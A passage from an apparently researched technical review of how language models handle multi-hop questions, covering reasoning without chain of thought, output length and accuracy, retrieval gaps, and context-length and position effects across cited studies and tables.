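| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

These questions show the effect of length better than most tests in the literature, because the later hops stay the same while new ones are added at the front. Astra surely knows where Einstein was born, yet its accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when the last added hop required that fact. Still, this is one family of questions, and 50 attempts at one question are much weaker evidence than 50 different questions. Subramani's rough summary is that Astra can manage four or five hops without writing out the steps, and Sol two or three.

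Models follow chains much more accurately when the prompt contains the facts. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of years with the Nobel laureates in physics, so it only had to find the matching entries. With the question and tables repeated, it made no mistakes at two and three hops and got more than 75% right at four. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, presents a suite of tests that use prompts and output limits to keep models from reasoning in writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives scores from September 2026 on one of these tests, a look-up task with chains of up to ten hops. GPT-5.5 scored 63%, and GPT-6 Astra got all 1,000 questions right.

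### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

Experiments on small models offer a reason for the compositionality gap. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model from scratch on invented facts. The model had eight layers, each working on the output of the one below. The researchers divided the facts into two groups. Both groups appeared in training as single facts, but only the first also appeared in two-hop questions.

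The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second hop used a fact from the first group. If the second hop used a fact from the other group, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued, although the model had learned both facts. Which group the first hop's fact came from mattered much less.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by where in the stack the model does each job:

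1. In a two-hop question, the lower layers work out the bridge entity, which appears by about the fifth layer.
2. The upper layers then have to look up a fact about the bridge entity.
3. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers already find the answer, and the upper layers only have to pass it on.
4. So for a fact that it has seen only on its own, the model never learns to do the look-up in the upper layers, where the second hop needs it.

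Two remedies support this explanation. Training the upper layers to look up single facts improved the failing cases. So did making the bottom four and top four layers share weights, so that the model in effect runs its input through the same layers twice. The second hop can then use whatever the model learned for the first.

If this is right, chain of thought helps for much the same reason as the loop. Once a model writes down the bridge entity, the name becomes part of its input and goes through the lower layers again, so the second hop becomes an ordinary single-hop question. This explanation would also fit GPT-6 Astra's results, since Astra has a looped design. Subramani suspects the loop is part of the reason for Astra's improvement, whereas OpenAI attributes it to a more intelligent model.

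Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same pattern when they trained small models on ordinary English biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered about 97% of single questions correctly, such as when someone was born, but only about 1% of questions like "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" Adding combined facts about some of the people to the training text raised accuracy on new two-hop questions about them to as much as 76%. Accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% on two-hop questions about everyone else and on all three-hop questions.

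These models are tiny, but the difficulty doesn't disappear quickly with scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) includes two-hop tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Every model got at least 99% of the single-hop questions right, but only the largest reached about 50% on two-hop questions. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came with the question.

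Large commercial models probably link facts in a less orderly way than Zhang and colleagues' model. Even in Llama 3 8B, Liu, Liu and colleagues could sometimes detect the final answer in earlier layers than the bridge entity, which shouldn't happen if the model completes one hop before starting the next. Khandelwal and Pavlick found no sign of the film's director inside Llama 3 3B when it correctly gave the director's year of birth. When the model had to translate an antonym into Spanish, however, they could see the antonym forming before the translation. The start and end of some chains are evidently linked strongly enough in the training text for a model to go straight from one to the other.

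### What counts as a direct answer?

The gain from chain of thought is the model's score when it writes out its steps minus its score when it answers directly. The direct score is hard to measure because a model asked for a direct answer may still reason in it. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, checked 20 published comparisons with direct answers, and in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its direct answer.

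They tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, and gave each question to each model in three ways:

- With chain of thought, the prompt asks the model to think step by step before answering.
- For a "requested" answer, the prompt asks for the final answer only, without any working.
- For a "forced" answer, the prompt is the same, but the researchers write the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and let it add at most 16 tokens.

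Ariel and colleagues took questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks), then used HotpotQA to check the findings from those three. For each condition, they averaged the results over 24 versions of the prompt.

Models often did not follow the request. On both maths benchmarks, 43% of requested answers were longer than 16 tokens. A model judge found reasoning steps, such as a calculation, in about two thirds of these long answers and in at most 1% of short ones. The extra text improved accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, 38.0% of requested answers were correct, compared with 17.7% of forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% with chain of thought.

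In one example, a boy wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and needs to know what to multiply 10 by instead. With chain of thought, a Qwen model wrote 218 tokens and reached the right answer, 3/2. When told to give only the answer, the model still explained the rule for dividing by a fraction, in 84 tokens. When forced to start with the boxed answer, it wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong because the answer should be only the multiplier.

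So a requested answer can already include much of the benefit that researchers are trying to measure. On 398 MATH-500 questions, chain of thought raised the accuracy of Qwen4-Max, a commercial Alibaba model run with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced answers. In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline also changed which model gained more.

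The wording of the request also affects the length of the answer. Every requested answer to GSM8K questions was long when the prompt gave no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings tested.

A forced answer is also an imperfect measure of ability without reasoning, because starting a model's reply for it can change how it behaves. One Qwen model rarely wrote any working on MATH-500 when the prompt asked for only the answer, yet it scored 36.2% that way and 50.7% when the researchers began its reply. Neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning, but a forced answer leaves the model little room to reason.

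### The small gain on HotpotQA

For HotpotQA, Ariel and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from the distractor setting, each with its ten paragraphs, and left out yes-or-no questions. They allowed up to 64 tokens for forced answers because some reference answers are long names. The table shows the median across models for each benchmark. Each gain is the median of the models' gains, so it may not equal the difference between two columns.

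| Benchmark | Requested | Forced | Chain of thought | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.7% | 25.9% | 92.1% | 50.6 points | 59.0 points |
| MATH-500 | 29.7% | 22.3% | 77.2% | 31.0 points | 43.6 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 58.8% | 56.0% | 78.6% | 20.5 points | 23.7 points |
| HotpotQA | 53.9% | 55.9% | 58.0% | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |

The average gains on HotpotQA were even lower than the medians, which suggests that writing the steps out hurt a few models quite badly. On average, chain of thought raised requested accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered forced accuracy by 1.3 points.

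Hidden reasoning explains little of the difference between the two baselines here. By the judge's figures, roughly 7% of requested answers to HotpotQA contained reasoning, compared with more than a quarter of those to the maths questions. Most long answers on HotpotQA were long names or sentences containing the answer.

The format of the answer had a larger effect. Of the requested answers, 20.1% had no usable answer box and 5.5% copied the placeholder from the instructions. Strict marking reads only the box, so it counts both as wrong, and the requested answers average 41.8% accuracy. The researchers' other rule, content marking, also accepts an answer outside the box if it matches the reference exactly after the usual clean-up, which raises the average to 49.3%. Forced answers score 51.5% under either rule because the reply starts inside the box.

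A researcher who used strict marking could therefore mistake a change of format for a gain from reasoning. Qwen3.5-122B, one of six larger models that Ariel and colleagues also tested, usually left its answer unboxed when the prompt asked for the answer alone. Chain of thought seems to raise its HotpotQA accuracy by 42.8 points under strict marking, but adds 2.9 points under content marking.

### Why does HotpotQA gain so little?

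These gains look odd next to Greenblatt's test, in which Gemini 3 Pro failed two thirds of the three-hop questions when it couldn't write out its steps. One likely reason is that HotpotQA supplies the documents. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) presents evidence that models can link two facts without writing when both appear in the prompt, as with Greenblatt's tables. This also fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation. A model that identifies the bridge entity only in its upper layers may be unable to recall the next fact from there, but it can still read that fact in a supplied paragraph.

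HotpotQA questions also have only two hops, and in about half of them the second hop doesn't clearly depend on the first. Those questions should be easier, since Greenblatt found that models are better at adding up several independent facts than at following a chain of the same length. The share of true chains is probably a little higher in Ariel and colleagues' sample, because excluding yes-or-no questions removes some of the comparison questions.

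But supplied documents and a short chain can't be the whole explanation. Wan and colleagues also supplied every fact in their tests, yet chain of thought greatly improved Qwen3-14B's answers to two-hop questions. Their false leads closely resembled the true facts, and the people and companies were invented, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. HotpotQA's questions are about real people and places, so a model may have learned part of the answer in training, and the distractors only need to share keywords with the question.

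Better reasoning may also be unable to fix many of the remaining errors on HotpotQA. With chain of thought, Qwen4-Max scored 98.9% on MATH-500 but only 66.0% on HotpotQA, on 100 questions from each. A model that strong should be able to find two facts in ten paragraphs more often than that. Some of its answers were probably right but worded differently from the reference, and better reasoning wouldn't make them match.

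Chain of thought helps much more on Omanic than on HotpotQA, but Omanic has longer chains and no documents, so comparing the two benchmarks can't separate those effects. Running the 29 models on HotpotQA without its paragraphs would test the effect of the documents more directly. If chain of thought then helped much more, the supplied documents would be the main reason for its small gain on HotpotQA.

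## Does accuracy fall as the model writes more?

Writing out the steps adds little to accuracy on HotpotQA, and one set of results suggests that writing a lot of text lowers it. In *ComposeRAG*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted a system's HotpotQA outputs by length. The system scored 0.70 under containment match when it generated fewer than 500 tokens and 0.29 when it generated more than 2,000.

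Under the per-token argument, every extra token is another chance to go wrong, so accuracy should fall like this. But ComposeRAG also writes more when a question is hard. It is a pipeline of prompts to a language model, mostly GPT-4o-mini in these tests. It splits a question into sub-questions, searches Wikipedia for each one, writes an answer, and checks that answer against the passages it found. If the check fails, it rewrites the search query and tries again. More sub-questions and failed checks therefore make the output longer.

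An optional short path skips the splitting when a single search is enough, which makes outputs for easy questions even shorter. Adding it cut the average output from 1,219 tokens to 832 and slightly raised a model judge's score from 0.680 to 0.695.

The sample is also small. Wu, Xu and colleagues ran the length analysis on 200 questions, split into five groups by output length. The group with the longest outputs scored 0.286. Two sevenths rounds to that figure, so the group could contain as few as seven questions.

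The longest outputs can score worst even when extra writing helps, because the extra writing can go to harder questions. On 200 MuSiQue questions, Wu, Xu and colleagues let the system start over up to three times when its final answer failed the check. Containment match rose from 0.340 with no restarts to 0.375 with up to three, or about seven more correct answers. But accuracy peaked for outputs with a total length of 4,000 to 5,999 tokens and dropped sharply above 6,000. The restarts went to questions that the system had already struggled with, and the researchers attribute the poor results of the longest outputs mainly to the difficulty of the questions.

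The other studies of output length don't use multi-hop questions. Most use maths problems, but their designs do more to separate length from difficulty.

### Comparing answers to different questions

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found a similar decline on six maths benchmarks, with longer responses less likely to be right, most clearly above 10,000 tokens. Responses near the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong because they were cut off, but the trend also held among responses that finished.

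The six benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. The 1.5B version of R1-Distill, one of the models, solved 84.9% of MATH500 problems but only 22.3% of 2025 AIME problems. If it wrote more on the AIME, sorting responses by length partly sorted them by benchmark.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) avoids that problem by using only MATH-500 and splitting each model's responses into ten equal groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in the third and fourth groups, 62.2% in the ninth and 44.4% in the tenth. The published percentages all match groups of 45 responses, which would make the 95% interval for the last figure roughly 31% to 59%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking barely declined and still got 84.4% of its longest responses right. Qwen3 writes very long responses to everything, so if every token carried a similar risk, its accuracy should have fallen more than DeepSeek-R1's. The paper interprets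 an unusually long response from DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the model is struggling.

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, measured how much longer wrong responses are than correct ones. They sampled ten responses per question from two 1.5B reasoning models, R1-Distill and DeepScaleR, using questions from GSM8K and MATH.

| Model and benchmark | Average length when right | Average length when wrong |
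|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, GSM8K | 667 tokens | 842 tokens |
| R1-Distill, MATH | 2,907 tokens | 6,521 tokens |
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 1,375 tokens | 3,069 tokens |
| DeepScaleR, MATH | 2,460 tokens | 6,106 tokens |

In their data, harder questions also got longer responses even when the model made no mistakes. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions that both it and R1-Distill got right ten times out of ten, and 2,833 on questions that it always got right but R1-Distill sometimes missed. DeepScaleR made no mistakes on either set, so wrong answers can't account for the difference.

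Comparisons across questions can show that length predicts errors, and Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest using length to spot unreliable responses. But these comparisons can't show that a shorter response to the same question would have been better. Hochlehnert and colleagues also lowered the limit on output length for three models, and accuracy fell. This is only weak evidence that long reasoning helps, since a limit cuts a chain of thought off instead of making it more concise.

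### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing several responses to the same question controls for differences in difficulty between questions. Su and colleagues ranked ten responses to each question from shortest to longest and calculated accuracy at each rank. In three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at the second-shortest response in two of them and the fourth-shortest in the other. For DeepScaleR on MATH, the shortest responses were the most accurate.

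A limit of about 8,000 tokens per response probably explains some of the fall in accuracy. A model that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no credit, and these responses are always among the longest. Wrong responses to MATH questions averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many of them must have come close to the limit.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) uses a more formal version of this method, with 16 chains of thought per question. The researchers subtract each question's average chain length from the length of each of its chains, do the same for correctness, and test whether the remaining differences are correlated. They leave out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because those contain no information about which lengths work better.

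Leaving out the easiest and hardest questions matters because length is related to accuracy mainly on the questions in between. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy on easy questions was high at almost any length, and accuracy on the hardest questions was low at every length. On questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest when the response was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and lower when the response was much shorter or much longer.

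Wang, Xu and colleagues also sampled 128 responses to each problem from two maths competitions. Longer responses to the same problem were less accurate. After reading some of the responses, they concluded that the model usually takes a wrong approach early, then writes more as it tries to recover.

In one of their examples, the model has to find the values of a number k for which a line touches a circle at exactly one point. In the shorter response, the model finds the line's equation, sets the line's distance from the circle's centre equal to the radius, and reaches the correct answer, 77. In the longer one, the model finds the same equation but then works it out again using two misplaced points, which gives a different line. The mistake and the text that follows from it make this response longer.

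Repeated sampling therefore rules out differences between questions as the cause, but it doesn't show whether length causes mistakes or the reverse. In a multi-hop question, a model that has found the wrong bridge entity may likewise keep searching for a fact that doesn't exist. Yadav and colleagues' finding that unneeded early hops tend to accompany wrong answers also fits this explanation.

### Restarting from a partly written answer

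Wang, Xu and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect by controlling what a model had already written. They made it continue from the opening part of a wrong response, and it did worse than when it started the same problem afresh, so the problem's difficulty can't explain the drop.

But every prefix came from a wrong response, so a longer prefix also contained more bad reasoning. Testing prefixes of the same length from correct responses would show whether length alone lowers accuracy. I would be surprised if those prefixes lowered it, since they already contain part of the solution.

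Training results from the same study also suggest that the link between length and error depends on how a model responds when it gets stuck. After standard reinforcement learning, wrong chains were noticeably longer than correct ones because the model often tried to fix a flawed start. After training that rewarded the model for abandoning poor attempts, correct, wrong and abandoned chains were about the same length.

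### Comparing chain of thought with direct answers

Another approach is to test models on the same items with and without chain of thought. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) did this with 95 models on 87 medical text tasks in nine languages, including classifying diagnoses, extracting information from patient records, and answering questions. Chain of thought lowered the average score of 82 of the models.

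For four of them, the researchers split each task's items into ten equal groups by the number of words in the chain of thought, then compared the chain-of-thought and direct-answer scores in each group. Both scores fell as the chains got longer. Chain length can't have lowered the direct-answer score, because a direct answer has no chain, so the items on which models wrote more must have been harder.

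The chain-of-thought scores fell further, though. GPT-4o scored roughly 5% lower with chain of thought than when answering directly in the groups with the shortest chains, and 15% lower in those with the longest. For MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model, the gap grew from about 5% to 22%. So chain of thought lowered scores more on the items where the models wrote more.

This doesn't prove that the extra words lowered the scores. The gaps are percentages of the direct score, so they can grow even if the number of points lost stays the same. A 3-point loss is 5% of a score of 60 but 10% of a score of 30. The models also chose how much to write, so the longest chains probably include many in which the model had already gone wrong. Content mattered too, since the gap was smaller when the chain covered more of the medical concepts in the patient's record.

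It's also unclear how far the result applies to multi-hop questions. Many of the clinical tasks involve picking information out of a text, and chain of thought usually made the models worse at them. But chain of thought made models much more accurate on Omanic's four-hop questions.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of instruction following, provides better evidence that length can do harm, but the harm comes from the length of the final answer. The study compares models with their reasoning mode on and off. Turning reasoning on lowered the pass rate for instructions labelled "Precision" by 8.5 percentage points, but by only 1.6 to 2.3 points among pairs of final answers of similar length. This makes sense because every extra word in the answer is another chance to break an exact instruction. However, choosing pairs of similar length may also favour cases in which reasoning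 changed the answer very little. The effect may also matter less for HotpotQA, where the answer is usually just a name or a short phrase.

### Training a model to write more

Training can also change how much a model writes. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 examples, most of the models wrote far more and scored lower.

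To keep knowledge and problem-solving strategy out of the test, Luo and colleagues also used random arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations. After training on 8,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these problems fell by 30%, while its average response grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens. They conclude that longer responses accumulate more errors.

But the training changed the model's skills as well as its response length. In one sample, a 1.5B model kept writing "wait" and restating equations, which suggests that it had learned the style of long reasoning without learning to check its work. Training on more examples then improved accuracy and shortened responses. After 32,000 examples, the 14B model scored 66% on the maths benchmarks, up from 50% before training, though its responses still averaged about 4,000 tokens. It's hard to see why length would cause the fall after 8,000 examples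 but not prevent this gain.

Su and colleagues trained models to prefer shorter responses, without using information about which answers were right. Responses became considerably shorter, with most of the reduction in wrong responses, and accuracy held up fairly well. If length had been a major cause of errors, we would expect accuracy to have improved noticeably.

### Several facts in one long answer

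Long answers that contain several facts let researchers see where errors occur. For *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) had a language model write five factual questions about each of 600 Wikipedia articles. They asked 16 models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, each question separately and then all five in one prompt. A language model graded the answers.

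Almost all the models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately than in one long answer. There, accuracy fell by about 5 points with each position, from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. No fact depended on the one before it, so the drop differs from the error propagation that can occur in a multi-hop chain.

The models may have found it harder to handle several requests at once, as Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest. Or the later questions may have been harder, since a question writer could easily start with an article's basic facts. The separate questions could settle this. If models also did worse on the fifth fact when asked about it alone, its position in the long answer wouldn't be the main cause.

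Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that right and wrong answers came in streaks. Models got the next fact right 45% of the time just after a correct answer, but only 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row. The researchers interpret this to mean that each mistake makes the next one more likely.

Differences between topics could produce the same streaks. Half of the articles were among the most viewed pages and half among the least viewed. Suppose models get 55% of the facts right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, and no answer affects any other. A run of mistakes would then usually mean the topic was obscure. The table compares the results under these assumptions with the published figures.

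| Answers just before | Next answer right (observed) | Next answer right (calculated, no influence) |
|---|---|---|
| One right | 45% | 46% |
| Three wrong | 24% | 25% |
| One wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Four right | 57% | 54% |

The streaks are not evidence of momentum, because the simple model matches them without it. I chose the 55% and 20% to fit, so the match doesn't rule momentum out. The simple model can't explain the fall in accuracy from the first fact to the fifth, because the mix of topics is the same at every position.

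### Does one false statement lead to another?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, split each biography into single facts, and checked each fact against Wikipedia and then Google. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. This share would have stayed level if every fact had the same risk of error, so the extra facts in longer biographies must have been less reliable.

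They first looked at whether errors cluster within a biography. A fact was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one just before it was wrong (correlation about 0.1). Facts two or more places apart showed no significant correlation. Their measure subtracts each biography's own error rate, so a biography with many errors, such as one of an obscure person, doesn't create a false link between its facts. The streak figures from Obaid ul Islam and colleagues don't include this correction.

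Zhao and colleagues then made the first sentence of each biography false and had GPT-4o write the rest. For Harrison Ford, they changed the date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The table shows the share of facts that were correct.

| Start of the biography | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Made false | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

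The false start made almost no difference to what followed. This is good evidence that a single mistake does not always make later text less reliable. In Sinha and colleagues' test, accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, but that test involved many mistakes in a row. The false-start result is also weak evidence about multi-hop questions, because few facts about Harrison Ford's career depend on the exact day of his birth, whereas the second hop in a chain like the Mother Love Bone question depends on the first.

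Passages also didn't become less accurate when more text came before them. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 200 words about a person's career after a section on early life. Lengthening the early-life section from about 100 words to about 400 lowered the career section's accuracy only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

Asking for more about the same subject lowered accuracy. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on early life and, in a separate response, 400 on career, 86.0% of the facts were correct. When it covered both subjects in each response, with 200 words on each, 88.3% were correct, although the total length was the same. The researchers call this "facts exhaustion", meaning that a model uses its most certain facts first, then less certain ones to fill the space.

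GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, for example, added that he became chief justice of a high court in 2009. The 100-word version correctly gave the start of his term as February 2010. A multi-hop question asks for one answer, so errors from filling space should matter much less there.

### A falling curve when length has no effect

Difficulty alone could produce ComposeRAG's scores. Suppose a system answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It gets 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right, however much it writes, but it tends to write more on the hard ones.

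| Correct answers | Under 500 tokens | 500 to 2,000 tokens | Over 2,000 tokens | All lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 40 of 50 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Hard questions | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All questions | 42 of 60 (70%) | 38 of 70 (54%) | 20 of 70 (29%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Accuracy in the bottom row falls from 70% to 29%, just as ComposeRAG's scores on HotpotQA do. But within each kind of question, accuracy is the same at every length. If writing more caused errors, accuracy would also fall along the first two rows. In this example, if the system kept every answer under 500 tokens, its overall accuracy would still be 50%.

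## How much of the fall comes from the documents the model must read?

Questions with more hops give a model more to read as well as more to write. A four-hop question usually needs four documents, often mixed in with others that don't help. Accuracy can therefore fall with more hops even if the model reasons equally well at every number of hops.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, give the example "Who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper The North Star?" One document names the publisher, Frederick Douglass, and another names his wife, Helen Pitts Douglass. A system can go wrong in three ways:

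- It never finds one of the documents. It might settle on William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper, and spend its remaining searches on Nell's marriage.
- It has both documents but overlooks one of them.
- It reads both and combines them wrongly, for instance by answering "Frederick Douglass".

All three produce a wrong answer, and you can't distinguish them from a curve of accuracy against hops. Suppose a system finds each needed document 90% of the time and, once it has them all, answers correctly 90% of the time regardless of the number of hops. It will score 73% on two-hop questions and 59% on four-hop questions, and the whole drop comes from failing to find documents.

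### How often is a document missing?

Wei and colleagues ran an existing search agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, on 1,000 MuSiQue questions and compared the passages it retrieved with the ones MuSiQue lists as necessary. The agent got 551 questions wrong, and in 382 of these (69%) at least one necessary passage was missing from the passages it retrieved. With a different search model, the share was 66%. The share rose from 62% of wrong answers at two hops to 81% at four.

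Some of that rise occurs because a four-hop question has four passages to miss instead of two. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which presents a way of training models to use tools, sorts 100 wrong MuSiQue answers by main cause. Irrelevant search results accounted for 47% to 50% of the errors at every hop count, though only about 20 of the answers were to four-hop questions. In 19 of the 100, the model had the right facts but still answered incorrectly. For example, when asked for the language of the country where a river rises, it found the country and its languages but chose the colonial-era language over the current official one.

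Wei and colleagues also tested whether the missing passages were out of reach or the agent had never looked for them. They kept the same search tool and documents but gave the agent a checklist of sub-questions to clear before answering, so any passage this version found must have been within reach all along. Wrong answers with missing evidence fell from 382 to 234, but total wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533.

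The first of those drops comes partly from how failures were labelled. When the new agent marked a sub-question on its checklist as done too early, Wei and colleagues counted the failure as a reasoning error, even if a passage was missing. The original agent had no checklist, so they counted the same failure as missing evidence. Reasoning errors rose from about 50 to about 140, so relabelling could explain up to 60% of the drop. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted the original agent's premature answers. They also report 50.2% accuracy for the new agent, which doesn't match 533 wrong answers out of 1,000.

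*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports that a system's retrieved passages were enough to answer only 49.1% of the 6,404 hops in MuSiQue's development set, and that the share fell at later hops. One reason is that a later search can depend on an earlier answer. For example, a system can't search for Belfast until an earlier hop has identified it as the place where Billy Giles died. Later hops can therefore fail more often even if the model reasons perfectly.

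The paper reports that the needed passage was missing in 30.7% of hops, and that in another 27.3% the system found the passage but it lacked the required fact. Together these make up 58% of hops, more than the 50.9% that weren't answerable, so some of these hops must have been answerable from other passages. The 27.3% is surprisingly high given that MuSiQue pairs each hop with a paragraph that is supposed to support it. A strict judge could explain part of it.

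### Wrong answers with all the evidence in hand

In *PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025), one agent splits the question into sub-questions, a second selects relevant passages from the ten that HotpotQA supplies, and a third adds anything the second missed. GPT-4o serves as all three agents and then answers from the selected evidence. About 37% of its wrong answers on HotpotQA, and 54% on MuSiQue, came even though the agents had retrieved all the needed evidence.

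The caption of the table with these figures describes them differently, as the error rate on questions with complete evidence. The numbers only fit the first description. On MuSiQue, for example, 97 of the 181 wrong answers is 53.6%. The other published percentages make it possible to work out the error rates as well:

| Benchmark | Evidence retrieved | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate (calculated) |
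|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Complete | 249 | 85 | 34% |
| HotpotQA | Incomplete | 251 | 144 | 57% |
| MuSiQue | Complete | 164 | 97 | 59% |
| MuSiQue | Incomplete | 99 | 84 | 85% |

Errors are much more common when the evidence is incomplete, but completing it would fix only some of them. If the questions with incomplete evidence had the same error rate as the others, the overall error rate on HotpotQA would fall from 46% to 34%. Similarly, when Nahid and Rafiei gave GPT-4o only the supporting facts in a separate test, it still missed the exact answer on 35% of HotpotQA questions and 61% of MuSiQue questions.

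The same test gives a rough estimate of how many errors distractors add. With all the benchmark's paragraphs in the prompt, GPT-4o missed 56% of questions on HotpotQA and 80% on MuSiQue, in each case about 20 points more than without the distractors. The prompt contained the necessary facts either way, so the extra errors come from having to pick them out.

The remaining errors aren't all failures of reasoning, because any answer that isn't an exact match counts as wrong. With only the supporting facts, GPT-4o had a token F1 of 77.8 on HotpotQA but an exact match of 64.8, so some of its "wrong" answers were probably right but worded differently. Evidence also seems to count as complete only if the system kept every sentence marked as a supporting fact. A question can be answerable without one of those sentences, which may be why GPT-4o correctly answered 43% of the HotpotQA questions with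 incomplete evidence.

### Does a longer context hurt multi-hop questions more?

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, tested GPT-4.1 on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from SQuAD, whose questions need only one passage. They varied the total length of the text given with each question and scored answers by exact match.

| Benchmark | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
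|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.575 | 0.405 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| SQuAD | 0.635 | 0.590 | 0.595 | 0.570 |

Dhara and Sheth write in their abstract that the fall on HotpotQA is nearly twice the fall on SQuAD, but in their results it is about four times as large (27 points against 6.5). The smaller GPT-4.1 mini lost 24.5 points on HotpotQA and 2.5 on SQuAD. They conclude that multi-hop reasoning is especially vulnerable to irrelevant text.

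The way they built the contexts undermines that conclusion. For each question, they kept up to 256 tokens around the reference answer and dropped the rest of the original text. They then added chunks from other questions in front of this passage, excluding any that contained the answer, until the context reached the target length.

The window normally holds all the evidence for a SQuAD question. A HotpotQA question needs two paragraphs out of ten, and the window has room for only two or three of typical length. If the ten are in random order, the two it needs are adjacent only a fifth of the time. So for most HotpotQA questions, the model was probably missing one of the two paragraphs at every length. For yes-or-no questions, the answer may not appear in the text at all, and the window is then just the earliest available stretch.

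The missing paragraph can't explain the fall on its own, since it was also missing at 256 tokens, but a shortcut might. If a question asks for a band and the short window mentions only one, a model can guess correctly without the first hop. In longer contexts, text from other HotpotQA questions may mention other bands, which a model can't rule out without the linking paragraph. The fall may therefore measure how quickly guessing stops working. Rerunning the test with both necessary paragraphs in every context would show how much of the fall remains.

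Dhara and Sheth also offer what they call a crude formula, in which a model's chance of success is proportional to the relevant share of the context raised to the power of the number of hops. As the context grows from 256 to 2,048 tokens, that share falls to about an eighth of its starting level, so accuracy should fall to an eighth of its starting level on SQuAD and a sixty-fourth on HotpotQA. SQuAD accuracy actually fell by a tenth and HotpotQA accuracy by about half.

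Wan and colleagues' tests, which kept every necessary fact in the context, provide better evidence. Extra text hurt a small model much more on four-hop questions than on one-hop ones, and irrelevant files in Sánchez's data room had a similar effect. If a test's questions with more hops also come with more text, its accuracy curve reflects both the added hops and the added text.

### Where the evidence sits

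Models often make better use of text near the beginning or end of a prompt than text in the middle. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, tested whether this matters for multi-hop questions. They gave each model 20 documents, varied the positions of those needed to answer the question, and counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo without chain of thought.

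| Position of the necessary documents | HotpotQA | MuSiQue, 2 hops | MuSiQue, 3 hops | MuSiQue, 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together at the start | 76.7 | 56.2 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| Together in the middle, from position 10 | 71.4 | 41.2 | 45.8 | 50.3 |
| Together at the end | 73.9 | 52.7 | 52.1 | 58.6 |
| Spread through the middle | 70.2 | 38.2 | 41.8 | 41.9 |

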